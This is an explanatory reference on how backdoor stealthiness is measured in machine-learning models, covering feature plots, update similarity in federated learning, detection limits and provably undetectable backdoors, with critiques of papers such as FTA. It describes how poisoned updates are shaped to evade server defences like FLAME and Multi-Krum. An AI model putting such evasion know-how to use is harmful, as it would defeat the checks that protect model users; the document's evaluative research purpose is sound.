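# Measuring how well a backdoor is hidden: feature plots, update similarity and their limits

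## What does it mean for a backdoor to be hidden, and from whom?

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a trained machine-learning model. When an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, the model gives an answer that an attacker chose in advance. On other inputs, it behaves normally. The first such attack, BadNets, dates from 2017. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training images and changed the labels of those images, so the network learned to associate the patch with the false label.

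Many later attacks aim for stealth as well as success, and papers often use two measurements as evidence of stealth. One is a plot in which the network's internal representations of triggered and clean images are mixed together. The other is a number showing that a malicious participant's update in shared training resembles the honest participants' updates. How much either measurement shows depends on what "hidden" means and who is looking for the backdoor.

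### One classifier, two ways to train it

Suppose a network is trained to sort small photographs into ten classes, including "dog" and "truck". The network is a ResNet18, a common design of moderate size, and its training set is CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 training images. Someone has slipped in 150 poisoned samples, which are images with a small patch in one corner (the trigger) and the label "truck", regardless of what they show. After training, the network classifies a photograph of a dog as "dog", but classifies the same photograph as "truck" when the patch is added.

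Two numbers describe how well such an attack works. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) measured both for BadNets on this network and dataset. With the trigger in 150 of the 50,000 training images (0.3%), the ASR was 100% and clean accuracy was 94.7%, the same as for a network without a backdoor, so a buyer who only measured accuracy on ordinary photographs would not notice the backdoor.

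The layers of a ResNet18 before the final one turn each image into a list of 512 numbers, called the penultimate-layer features, and the final layer computes the class from these features alone. A working trigger therefore has to change the features of the dog with the patch enough that the final layer classifies it as "truck". The features of images with the trigger may lie among those of real trucks or form a separate group. Researchers call the tendency to form separate groups latent separability, and feature plots are meant to reveal it.

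The same classifier could also come out of federated learning, in which many clients (phones, say, or hospitals) keep their images to themselves while a server coordinates the training. In each round the server sends the current global model to some of the clients. Each one trains it further on its own data and returns an update, the difference between its locally trained parameters and the global model it received. Under the standard scheme, FedAvg, the server then adds a weighted average of the updates to the global model:

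$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta\theta_t^{(k)}$$

Here $\Delta\theta_t^{(k)}$ is the update from client $k$, $n_k$ is the number of training examples it holds, and $n$ is the total over the clients in that round. For a ResNet18, an update is a vector of roughly 11 million numbers. Honest clients return benign updates, and a client the attacker controls returns a malicious one. The malicious share can be very small. In *DOPA*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 clients, one of them an attacker, and had the server pick 10 at random in each of 50 rounds. About five of the 500 updates the server received would have been malicious.

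### Who can inspect what

The people and systems that might notice the backdoor in the truck classifier hold different evidence.

| Observer | Can inspect | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset curator | Training images, their labels, and the features a model computes from them | Knowledge of which samples carry a trigger |
| Federated server | Each client's update and the global model | The clients' data and their local training |
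| Model auditor | The weights, and the model's response to any test image | The trigger, and often the training data |
| User of the finished model | Inputs as they arrive and the model's answers | The weights and the training history |

The roles overlap somewhat. A federated server holds the global model, so its operator can run it on test images or examine its weights as an auditor would, but cannot see a client's photographs. *STAIN-FL* (Kaur, Mohan and colleagues, 2026), a study of backdoors in federated video surveillance, traces the vulnerability of federated learning to this restriction.

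Defences fall into similar groups. In NIST's survey, some methods clean the training data, often by looking for outliers among the features. Others try to reconstruct the trigger from the trained model or look for anomalies in the model itself, and in federated learning, some aggregation rules try to identify and exclude malicious updates. A backdoor can evade one of these defences and be caught by another, so calling it "stealthy" is incomplete without specifying the observer.

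In *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) require a definition of stealthiness to start from the defender's perspective and use the defender's knowledge. They study vertical federated learning, in which organisations hold different facts about the same people. For example, a maker of wearables has activity data, a clinic has health records, and an insurer wants a risk score. Each contributor sends the insurer an embedding, a vector that its part of the network computes from its data, so the insurer is the natural defender and embeddings are what it can check.

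The BackSplitVFL attack relies on a definition of "hidden" that ignores the defender. It keeps its malicious embeddings no longer than the longest clean one. Hardly any clean embeddings come near that length, so a simple cut-off at the 99th percentile of clean lengths exposes the attack. The insurer can also compare the contributors' embeddings with one another, which no single contributor can do.

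A researcher who draws a feature plot knows which images carry the trigger and colours them accordingly, but a real curator doesn't have this information. Tajalli and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own measurements, many of which need the trigger, the poisoned data or the model's internals. A visible gap between red and blue points is evidence that a difference exists, but it doesn't show whether someone could find that difference without the colours.

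### What papers call stealthiness

In the weakest sense, a backdoor is hidden if it leaves the model's accuracy on clean data largely unchanged. Kaur and colleagues call an attack stealthy if clean accuracy, averaged over the attack phase, drops by less than 5% from its level in the five rounds before. They chose 5% because accuracy already swings by 2–3% when clients train on non-IID data, meaning that the data distribution differs between clients. Under FedAvg, intermittent poisoning met this criterion, with a mean drop of 1.66%, but continuous poisoning did not, with a mean drop of 7.51%. Qin and colleagues compute average accuracy with the attack minus average accuracy without it. On CIFAR-10, the difference stayed within 0.2 percentage points under 11 of 13 aggregation rules, but accuracy fell by 3.48 points under a defence that relies on differential privacy.

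These accuracy figures are worth reporting because a sudden loss of accuracy would alert anyone, but they are weak evidence of stealth. A backdoor by definition leaves ordinary behaviour unchanged, and even the plain patch in the truck example passes this test, at 94.7% against 94.7%. A server that examines updates, or a curator who examines features, has information that the accuracy figure does not contain.

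A second meaning is that a person looking at the inputs cannot see the trigger. WaNet warps the image slightly, and BppAttack reduces the precision of its colours. Kaur and colleagues use natural conditions such as low light as the trigger, so an inspector sees a dark video with nothing foreign in it. An invisible change to the pixels must still change the features enough to flip the model's answer, so a curator who examines the network's features may still find signs of the backdoor.

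The rest of this reference examines two measures, feature overlap and update similarity. Feature overlap is used to claim that a backdoor is hidden from the curator. It means that triggered inputs lie among clean inputs of the target class in feature space, and Qi and colleagues designed two attacks, Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend, to achieve it. Update similarity is used to claim that a backdoor is hidden from the server. It means that a malicious update is about as close to the benign updates, in distance or direction, as they are to one another.

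Finally, some papers treat a backdoor as stealthy if it evades named defences. Qin and colleagues tested their attack against a dozen of them. On mildly non-IID data, with one malicious client, the ASR was 99.12% under the defence Flame but 42.75% under Krum, a rule that keeps only an update lying close to its neighbours. This is better evidence than an accuracy figure because an actual defence was tried and failed. However, it covers only the defences tested, and a new defence may check something they did not. Attackers can also adapt to defences. NIST notes that determined attackers can get past aggregation defences by adding constraints to the optimisation that produces their updates. An update may therefore look normal because the attacker trained it to pass that particular check.

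### Latent stealthiness and footprints

Tajalli and colleagues offer a vocabulary that brings some order to this. Latent stealthiness is the ideal property that people have in mind when they call a backdoor hidden: the difficulty of telling a backdoored system from a benign one under all relevant inspections. Nobody can observe it directly, because no finite set of metrics, visual checks and defences covers every way of looking. ("Latent" here means unobserved. It has nothing to do with the latent space of a network, although the field uses the same word for both.)

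Researchers can observe a backdoor's footprints, which are measurable differences between clean and backdoored behaviour in one space: the inputs, the features or the parameters. Every stealth metric measures some footprint as a proxy for latent stealthiness. A large footprint is direct evidence against the claim that the backdoor is hidden, at least from observers with access to that space, but a small one shows only that this measurement found little. The footprint may be quite different in the other spaces, and none of the ten attacks in the study had the smallest footprint in all three.

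A footprint metric also depends on an assumption about what backdoors look like. The network learns "patch means truck" from the training data much as it learns "wheels mean truck". NIST reports that Khaddaj and colleagues showed formally that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features without further assumptions about the attack. They could detect backdoors once they assumed that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. Looking for a separate cluster in a plot similarly assumes that the trigger produces one.

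### Detection rates and the best possible detector

A detector is any procedure that flags suspicious items, which may be images, updates or whole models. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of triggered or malicious items that it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean items that it flags. Most detectors compute a score and flag everything above a threshold, so lowering the threshold raises both rates. The ROC curve plots TPR against FPR over all thresholds, and the area under it (AUC) summarizes the detector in one number. The AUC equals the probability that a random triggered item scores higher than a random clean one, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

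Zhao and colleagues report their results this way. They scored embeddings by abnormal size and by deviation from the benign distribution. The AUC was close to 1.0 for effective attacks but fell to about 0.6–0.7 where the ASR was below 20%. Without the ASR, those lower values would suggest that the backdoor was well hidden, when more likely there was hardly any backdoor to find. It made little difference that the insurer didn't know the true classes, since AUC values computed with and without class labels had a correlation of up to 0.98.

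An AUC describes one detector. To ask about all of them at once, let $P$ be the distribution of clean items as the observer receives them, and $Q$ the distribution of triggered items. A detector amounts to a region $A$ of the space, and it flags whatever falls inside. Its TPR is then $Q(A)$ and its FPR is $P(A)$. Call the difference between the two its advantage. The largest advantage that any region can achieve is, by definition, the total variation distance between the distributions:

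$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \max_{A}\,\bigl|\,Q(A) - P(A)\,\bigr|$$

The best region consists of all points where triggered items are more probable than clean ones. If the distance is 0, no detector does better than guessing, and if it is 1, some detector makes no mistakes. If the distance is $\delta$, the ROC curve rises at most $\delta$ above the diagonal, so the AUC is at most $\tfrac{1}{2} + \delta - \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2$.

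Now suppose the observer throws away the full item $x$ and keeps only a statistic $T(x)$, such as a length, an angle, or a pair of coordinates on a plane. A detector that works on the statistic flags $x$ whenever $T(x)$ falls in some region $B$. But the set of all $x$ for which that happens is itself a region of the original space, so an observer with the full data could have used it too. Writing $P_T$ and $Q_T$ for the distributions of the statistic,

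$$\mathrm{TV}(P_T, Q_T) \le \mathrm{TV}(P, Q).$$

A fixed statistic can hide a difference between triggered and clean data, but it cannot create one. The statistic has to be fixed in advance because a researcher who picks it after seeing which points are triggered, and judges it on the same few points, can find a gap that is due to chance alone. Genuine separation under one fixed statistic therefore shows that the full data differ. Overlap does not show that the full data are the same, so it does not establish that the backdoor is hidden.

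### How a plane can hide a large gap

Here is an example of how much information a statistic can lose. Suppose that the features of clean trucks and of triggered images each follow a Gaussian distribution in 512 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and that the two means are 4 standard deviations apart. The best detector measures each point's position along the line through the two means and places the threshold halfway between them. Its TPR is 97.7% and its FPR is 2.3%, so its advantage, and hence the total variation distance, is about 0.95. The AUC is $\Phi(4/\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.998$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

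Projecting everything onto a random plane keeps, on average, 2/512 of the squared distance between the means, which reduces it from 16 to 0.0625. The typical gap is therefore $\sqrt{0.0625} = 0.25$, while the spread of each cloud is still 1 in every direction on the plane. The best AUC on a typical plane is $\Phi(0.25/\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.57$, and the total variation distance is about 0.10.

The truck classifier has 5,000 genuine trucks and 150 poisoned samples under the same label. The detector that uses all 512 features would flag about 147 of the poisoned samples and 114 of the genuine trucks. The best detector on the plane, with its threshold again halfway, would flag about 82 poisoned samples and about 2,250 genuine trucks. A scatter plot of the plane would show two clouds on top of each other, and a reader could easily conclude that the features do not differ.

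The values 0.25 and 0.57 show that overlap in two dimensions is compatible with almost perfect separability in 512. They can't be used to predict what a t-SNE plot would look like, because real features are not Gaussian and t-SNE works differently from projection onto a random plane. That projection is linear, while t-SNE, which produced most of the plots in backdoor papers, is nonlinear and arranges points so that close neighbours tend to stay close.

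The example makes detection look easier than it is in one respect. The best detector uses the direction of the line through the two means, which a curator with no labelled triggered images would have to find in a 512-dimensional space. A large total variation distance means that a good detector exists, but not that the curator can find it.

### Undetectability as a mathematical definition

Cryptographers have made a precise notion out of that last gap, between a difference that exists and a difference that someone can find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a client who pays an outside firm to train a classifier. An honest firm runs an agreed procedure and returns a model $h$. A dishonest firm runs another procedure and returns a model $\tilde{h}$, and keeps a secret key with which it can alter an input slightly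 and so change the model's answer. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every algorithm $A$ that runs in polynomial time,

$$\bigl|\Pr[A(h) = 1] - \Pr[A(\tilde{h}) = 1]\bigr| \le n^{-\omega(1)}$$

The right-hand side is a quantity that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in the security parameter $n$, which plays a role similar to key length. The left-hand side is again the advantage, TPR minus FPR, but here the detector inspects whole models and must have a feasible running time. The total variation distance can therefore be large even when every practical detector performs close to chance.

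The definition also specifies what the detector can access. In the white-box version, the detector sees the full description of the model, including its weights. In the black-box version, it can only submit inputs and read the outputs. A third version, statistic-access undetectability, allows only averages over the data distribution, such as the expected loss, and requires them to agree within a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The accuracy criterion of Kaur and colleagues is a modest requirement, since it resembles this third version with accuracy as the only average and a tolerance of 5%.

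Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such backdoors exist under standard cryptographic assumptions. Their black-box construction works for any classifier if secure digital signatures exist. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the altered model and the original disagree. However, someone who reads the weights may well notice the added components.

The white-box constructions are stronger but apply only to networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and fixed. The dishonest firm uses the agreed algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. In the first construction, detecting the backdoor means distinguishing ordinary random weights from weights with a faint regular pattern along one secret direction. This is as hard as certain lattice problems that cryptographers believe are intractable. The construction resembles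 the Gaussian example, but with the secret direction made as hard as possible to find. Given unlimited computing time, a polynomial number of samples would be enough to tell the two kinds of weights apart. The second construction rests on a different hardness assumption.

Even this backdoor is hidden only from some observers. In the lattice construction, the attacker activates it by adding the same secret key to any input. An auditor with the weights and the training data learns nothing about the backdoor, but a user who recognises one altered input and has the original can subtract the original to get the key, then activate the backdoor on any input.

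Most papers on backdoors support their claims with measurements rather than proofs. Goldwasser and colleagues observe that this empirical literature uses undetectability "in a colloquial way", and they warn of a cat-and-mouse game between attacks and defences when formal definitions are missing. Their theorem relies on an unproven hardness assumption, but it covers every efficient detector of a stated kind, including those not yet invented, whereas a feature plot or a cosine similarity covers one statistic on one set of samples. The white-box theorems do not extend to a ResNet18 trained end to end in the ordinary way, so a researcher who claims that a backdoor in such a network is hidden has to rely on such measurements.

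## How do papers use the two measures to argue that a backdoor is hidden?

*FTA* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses both feature overlap and update similarity to argue that its backdoor is hidden. FTA is an attack on federated learning. Many earlier attacks add the same patch to every image, but FTA uses a small generative network to compute a different faint pattern for each one. The attacker keeps training that network as the global model changes. The paper reports an ASR above 98% and success against eight defences, and explains the result with two t-SNE plots of features and two plots comparing updates.

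Applied to the truck classifier, the FTA paper's explanation is that a patch in the corner of a dog photograph gives the network a new feature to detect. Training has to connect that feature to "truck", and the extra changes make the malicious update look unusual. FTA's pattern instead gives the dog photograph features like a truck's, so the network can classify it with the weights it already uses for trucks. The paper calls this reusing the "benign routing". Because the parameters change little, the malicious update resembles the benign ones, and a server that looks for unusual updates misses it.

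| Step | Support in the paper | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered inputs overlap with the target class | One t-SNE plot, judged by eye | Measured, on a plane |
| The network reuses its ordinary route to that class | The overlap | Inferred |
| The parameters change little | High ASR despite limits on update length | Inferred |
| Malicious updates resemble benign ones | Two plots with no named metric | Measured, relative to another attack |
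| Eight defences fail | ASR under each defence, for some on one dataset only | Measured |
| They fail because the updates are similar | Consistency with the steps above | Inferred |
| Two further defences, FLTrust and DnC, would fail | Results under other defences | Untested |

### What the feature plots compare

For the t-SNE plots, Qiao and colleagues took 1,000 clean images, spread evenly over the classes, and added triggers to another 100 picked at random. They recorded the output of the last convolutional layer for every image and used t-SNE to place the images on a plane. They drew one plot for a global model poisoned with a square patch and one for a global model poisoned with FTA. The triggered images form a cluster clearly separate from the target class in the square-patch plot, but lie on top of the target class in the FTA plot.

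This is a small comparison. With ten classes, the target class contributes about 100 clean images, and about ten of the 100 randomly chosen images would belong to it even without a trigger. One plot per attack doesn't show how much the result would change with other images or another training run. The two plots also differ in both the model and the trigger.

It is unclear which dataset the plots show. It is given as CIFAR-10 in the text but as Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, in the caption. The caption is probably right, because the target label in the text is "7", which is the sneaker class in Fashion-MNIST, and "sneaker" is the paper's listed target for that dataset. The target for CIFAR-10 is "truck", which is label 9. Qiao (2025) has published the code as *Code for the research "FTA"*, so other researchers could try to redraw the figure.

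The choice of dataset affects the argument because each dataset is paired with a different network. For Fashion-MNIST, Qiao and colleagues used a small network in which the two fully connected layers after the last convolutional layer hold about 98% of the parameters. For CIFAR-10, they used a ResNet18, which has nearly all its parameters in the convolutional layers.

### From features to parameters

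Overlap implies a shared route if the features are identical. If a triggered dog had exactly the same features as some truck, every later layer would produce the same output for both, and those layers would need no change. But overlap on a plane doesn't establish that the features are identical, as the Gaussian example showed.

The argument about routing also applies only to the layers after the one plotted. Qiao and colleagues write that the last fully connected layer holds 62% of a ResNet18's parameters. In a standard ResNet18 with ten classes, that layer has 5,130 of roughly 11 million parameters, or less than 0.05%. Chen (2023), in *Robust backdoor attack against federated learning*, a master's thesis by one of FTA's co-authors, gives the same percentage for the "final FC layer (or blocks in ResNet)", so the 62% presumably includes convolutional blocks. For the truck classifier, an unchanged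 final layer would leave more than 99.9% of the update's parameters unexplained. The FTA paper also argues that FTA disturbs the convolutional filters less than a patch does, but the evidence is again the t-SNE plot.

A more direct test would be to replace the later layers of the malicious client's trained model with those of an honest client's model, then measure the attack success rate again. If triggered inputs take the same route through the model as clean inputs, the rate should hardly fall.

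An update may also be small for a simpler reason. FTA's pattern generator is trained to produce patterns that make the current global model output the target class, subject to a limit on their size. Its objective has no term for feature similarity. If the global model already classifies many triggered images as trucks before the malicious client trains it, that training needs to change the model very little, whatever the t-SNE plot looks like. Applying such patterns to a global model that has never received a malicious update would show how large this effect is. A high success rate would mean that the patterns cause misclassification even in a clean model, and that only part of the measured ASR comes from a hidden rule.

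Qiao and colleagues conclude that FTA needs a much smaller update than other attacks, mainly because it keeps a higher ASR on most datasets under norm clipping. This defence shortens any update longer than a bound, which the server in their experiments sets from the average length in each round. Their conclusion is plausible, but the lengths themselves would be better evidence. The overview of the attack in Chen's thesis includes a stage in which the attacker adaptively clips the malicious update, while FTA's overview has no such stage. If the attacker clips the update, its normal length is not evidence about features.

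The later paper *Beyond Corner Patches* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026) treats the two properties as separate goals. Its training objective for malicious clients has one term that pushes a triggered image's features away from those of its clean version, and another that keeps the local model's parameters close to the global model's. This doesn't refute FTA's account, because features can move away from the clean version and towards the target class at the same time. But the explicit parameter term suggests that Herath and colleagues did not expect the features alone to keep the update hidden.

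### From similar updates to failed defences

The caption of FTA's other two plots states that FTA's malicious updates are more similar to benign updates than the patch attack's updates are. It doesn't specify whether the metric is Euclidean distance, cosine similarity or something else. The comparison also favors FTA, because the patch attack is easy to spot. A server compares a malicious update with benign ones, so the useful baseline is how much the benign updates differ from one another.

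The tests against defences are stronger evidence. FLAME groups updates by cosine distance and discards the outliers, and Multi-Krum keeps the updates with the smallest Euclidean distances to the others. FTA reached an ASR of nearly 100% against both defences on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. On Fashion-MNIST, Multi-Krum sometimes filtered out FTA's updates, which delayed the backdoor but didn't stop it. If the caption is right about the dataset, the plots also come from Fashion-MNIST, where the malicious updates were sometimes unusual enough for Multi-Krum to reject.

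Qiao and colleagues use FLAME's failure as proof that the malicious updates have high cosine similarity to benign ones. This reasoning is partly circular, because they also use that similarity to explain why FLAME fails. The only independent support is the pair of plots, which don't have a named metric.

The paper offers another explanation for some of the results. On Tiny-ImageNet and FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, FLAME was fairly weak against other attacks too. Qiao and colleagues attribute this to non-IID data, which makes the cosine similarity between benign updates naturally low, so a malicious update can pass. The malicious update then doesn't have to look normal, because there is no tight group of normal updates to compare it with. But FLAME stopped the other attacks on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, so FTA's success there is better evidence that its updates are less conspicuous.

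Qiao and colleagues' argument is weakest for the defences they did not test. They write that FTA can evade FLTrust because FLTrust uses cosine similarity, as FLAME does, and that FTA can evade DnC because it evaded two other methods that filter whole updates. But FLAME compares the clients' updates with one another, while FLTrust compares each update with one that the server computes from a small trusted dataset. An update can be close to the other clients' updates and still be far from the server's.

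*Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning via Adaptive Layer-wise Gradient Alignment* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports very different results for defences that use the same measure. With a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the patch attack BadNets had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 7% under FLAME but 89% under FLTrust. On CIFAR-100, an existing attack, LP, had an average ASR of 73% under FLAME but failed under DeepSight, although both defences cluster updates by cosine distance.

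### Distance as the goal of an attack

Some attacks are designed to make the distances between updates look normal. An early example comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Knowledge Distillation-Based Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning*. They simulated one round of training a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with 4 attackers and 96 benign clients, and drew heat maps of the Euclidean and cosine distances between all 100 updates. With ordinary poisoning, the four malicious updates stood out in both heat maps.

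Wang and colleagues argue that false labels make malicious updates differ from benign ones. Training on a dog image labelled "truck" lowers the model's score for "dog" on that image, while a benign client's training raises it, so the two push some parameters in opposite directions. To reduce this conflict, their attack also uses knowledge distillation, which trains the local model to imitate outputs derived from the current global model. In the new heat maps, the malicious updates were closer to the benign ones in Euclidean distance than some benign outliers were, and the cosine distances also looked normal. They conclude that it is "hard to discriminate" between such an update and a benign one.

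These heat maps are more informative than FTA's comparison because they include the distances between benign clients. But they cover only one round on one dataset, and the conclusion drawn from them is much broader. On EMNIST, another set of handwritten characters, the same variant of the attack failed against both Multi-Krum and FLAME. Wang and colleagues suggest that malicious updates lie relatively further from benign ones when the dataset and model are simpler. A variant that kept the local model closer to the global one passed both defences on EMNIST, but only when four attackers divided the trigger among themselves.

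Yang and colleagues tracked the distances between client updates over 300 rounds. In each round the server picked ten clients, one of them malicious. For each update they summed the squared Euclidean distances to the other updates in the round, and they made similar plots for cosine distance and Manhattan distance (the sum of the absolute differences between parameters). The curves for BadNets lie far above those for benign clients, while the curves for their own attack lie close to the benign ones, which they present as evidence of stealthiness. Their attack limits the size of each layer's update to that of the same layer in the previous global update, so the plots partly confirm that the attack does what they designed it to do.

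They also measured how often each defence accepted the updates, which is more useful for judging whether the attack gets through. With a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum accepted the malicious client in 68% of rounds and benign clients in 38% on average. Under FLAME, the rates were 88% and 64%. Both defences clearly failed, but the malicious updates were still distributed differently from benign ones. A server that flagged every update Multi-Krum accepts would have a true-positive rate of 68% and a false-positive rate of 38%, an advantage of 0.30. This would be a poor defence with one malicious client in ten, but it shows that a malicious update can be distinguishable because it looks more typical than benign updates usually do.

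*Stealth by Conformity* (2025) shows curves for Euclidean distance and cosine similarity, then offers a t-SNE plot of the updates as "further evidence". In the plot, the malicious update lies among the others instead of at the edge. Since t-SNE works from the distances between the same updates, the plot adds little independent support.

### Opposite readings of feature plots

Feature plots leave more room for interpretation than distances, because readers have to decide how much overlap is enough to call a backdoor hidden. In *DRL-CLBA*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe an attack on speech classifiers that leaves the labels of the poisoned samples unchanged. In their t-SNE plot, the poisoned samples form "a distinct cluster" that overlaps with the benign samples of the same class but is "slightly offset" from them. Yet the paper concludes that the poisoned samples are "representationally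 indistinguishable from benign ones". If the offset is real, a detector could use it to tell the poisoned samples from the benign ones.

Spectral signatures, one of the defences that Huang and colleagues name, would bear directly on this because it searches the features of each class for outliers. The abstract claims strong resistance to it, but the paper's results are for fine-tuning, pruning and STRIP, which examines how uncertain the model's answers are. The description of the plot also has a mismatch like the one in FTA. It gives the task as keyword spotting but names a dataset that the paper otherwise uses for recognising speakers.

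*BadPromptFL* (2025), which attacks models that link images and text, compares triggered and clean images in feature plots. It takes separation between them as demonstrating that the backdoor has its own region to exploit, and partial overlap as a sign of stealthiness. Because both results count in the attack's favour, the plots can't test whether the backdoor is hidden.

Papers on defences use similar plots to argue that a backdoor can be detected or has been weakened. *SABRE-FL* (2025) shows a clear gap between clean and backdoored images and uses it to justify a detector. In *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), most triggered images form a separate cluster before the defence and rejoin clean images of their own class afterwards. The paper presents this as evidence that the backdoor is weaker.

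Overlap can therefore mean that a backdoor is hidden or that it no longer works, depending on which class the triggered images overlap with. If triggered images of dogs lie among clean images of dogs, the attack has probably failed. If they lie among images of trucks, the target class, it may be working without forming a separate cluster. FTA is inconsistent about which class the features should match. Its formal problem statement requires features similar to those of the same image without the trigger, while the rest of the paper requires features similar to those of the target class. Readers can tell which has happened only if the plot identifies both the original class and the target class.

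### Explanation, evidence and prediction

Using a figure to explain a result requires less evidence than using it to predict the next result, but papers often switch between these uses without noting the change.

Researchers who already know that an attack passed FLAME may use update similarity to explain why. To support that explanation, they need to show that changing the similarity changes the outcome, and they need to measure the same similarity that the defence checks. Yang and colleagues come close with an experiment on CIFAR-10 using the VGG19 network. FLAME accepted the malicious update in 1% of rounds when its size was unlimited, and in 90% when the attacker limited the size of the update as a whole. This is good evidence that making the update resemble the previous global update helped it pass. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of length from that of direction, because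 the attacker applies the limit after each pass through the data, which alters the rest of the training. A corresponding experiment for FTA would vary the degree of feature overlap, keep the ASR constant, and check whether the updates change as the argument implies.

A claim that the backdoor is hidden requires error rates for a specified observer trying to detect it. If the observer is a federated server, a distance curve close to the benign average is not enough, because even a small gap can be easy to detect when benign updates vary little. If the observer is a curator, the detector should use the full features, not their positions in a two-dimensional plot. In both cases, the researchers need enough rounds, clients and training runs to estimate how much benign behaviour varies.

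Predicting that an untested defence will fail is harder still. Researchers can safely do so if the defence depends only on quantities they have measured and found to be normal. Otherwise, they need evidence that predictions based on the same measure were correct for other attacks and defences. FTA's claim about FLTrust has neither kind of support.

New defences may also measure something different. The one in *Defending the Edge* (2025) looks for clients whose models produce representations with unusually low variance, and separately for updates that are too large. Normal distances and angles between updates don't guarantee normal variance in the representations. The paper also predicts that no backdoor attack can remain effective while evading the variance check and keeping its updates at a normal size. That prediction needs the same kind of support, including tests against attackers who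 know about the variance check and try to pass it.

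## How does t-SNE turn a network's features into a picture?

A feature plot starts with a trained model and a set of images. For the truck classifier, a researcher might run 1,000 clean images and 100 triggered ones through the network, as Qiao and colleagues did for FTA, and record the output of one layer, often the penultimate one. The penultimate layer of a ResNet18 gives a table with 1,100 rows, one per image, and 512 columns. t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) replaces the 512 columns with two, which are the image's coordinates on a plane. The researcher then colours the points by class and marks the triggered ones.

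Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) introduced the method in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*. They used class labels only to colour the points, not to position them. Likewise, in a backdoor plot, the algorithm positions the points without information about which images carry the trigger.

### Shortening the table first

Researchers often reduce the number of columns before running t-SNE. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most and describes each point by its position along the first few. Van der Maaten and Hinton reduced their data to 30 dimensions in all their main experiments, which sped up the distance calculations and removed some noise. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a review by 21 specialists, cautions that this step can affect the picture, especially if it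 discards a large share of the variance.

The step can matter for backdoors because PCA ranks directions by variance, and a small group of triggered images adds little variance even when it lies far from the other images. In the earlier Gaussian example, 150 poisoned samples lay 4 standard deviations from 5,000 genuine trucks. That gap raises the variance along the line between the two means only from 1 to about 1.45. The features of a real network vary much more in some directions than in others, particularly when the plot includes ten classes. If 30 other directions have a variance above 1.45, PCA removes most of the gap before t-SNE begins.

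### From distances to neighbour probabilities

t-SNE doesn't try to reproduce distances. For each point $x_i$, it converts the distances to all other points into probabilities that sum to 1, with most of the weight on the nearest ones:

$$w_{ij} = e^{-d_{ij}^2/(2\sigma_i^2)}, \qquad p_{j|i} = \frac{w_{ij}}{\sum_{k\neq i} w_{ik}}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between points $i$ and $j$, and the bandwidth $\sigma_i$ controls how quickly the weight $w_{ij}$ falls with distance. Suppose the dataset contains a triggered photograph and only two other images, a truck at squared distance 1 from it and a dog at squared distance 4, and that $2\sigma_i^2 = 1$. The truck gets a weight of $e^{-1} \approx 0.368$ and the dog $e^{-4} \approx 0.018$. Dividing each weight by their sum gives neighbour probabilities of about 0.95 and 0.05. The dog is twice as far away as the truck, but its probability is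 about a twentieth of the truck's.

Squared distances of 101 and 104 would give the same two probabilities at this bandwidth, because only the difference between the squared distances matters. t-SNE therefore treats a triggered image as having near neighbours even when the image lies far from everything else.

The user doesn't choose the bandwidths directly. Instead, the user sets one number for the whole dataset, the perplexity, defined as

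$$\mathrm{Perp}(P_i) = 2^{H(P_i)}, \qquad H(P_i) = -\sum_j p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i}$$

Here $P_i$ is the set of probabilities for point $i$, and $H$ is its Shannon entropy in bits. On the web page *t-SNE*, Van der Maaten explains perplexity using a fair die with $k$ sides, which has perplexity $k$. The photograph in the example has a perplexity of 1.21, or little more than one effective neighbour. Raising $2\sigma_i^2$ to 10 would change the probabilities to 0.57 and 0.43 and the perplexity to 1.98. For each point, the algorithm searches for the bandwidth that gives the requested perplexity, typically between 5 and 50. Points in dense regions get small bandwidths and points in sparse regions get large ones.

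The truck's probability as a neighbour of the photograph generally differs from the photograph's probability as a neighbour of the truck. t-SNE averages the two and divides by the number of points $n$, so that the values for all ordered pairs sum to 1:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{p_{j|i} + p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

Van der Maaten and Hinton chose the averaged form to handle outliers. With a single bandwidth for the whole dataset, an outlier's joint probabilities would all be almost zero, and its position on the plane would hardly affect the result. With averaging, each point's probabilities add up to more than $1/2n$, so an isolated triggered image is still tied to some of the others. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses this minimum to prove that t-SNE cannot show how extreme an outlier is.

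### Placing the points

On the plane, each image has a position $y_i$, and t-SNE measures the similarity of two positions with a different function, the Student-t kernel:

$$t_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2}, \qquad q_{ij} = \frac{t_{ij}}{\sum_{k\neq l} t_{kl}}$$

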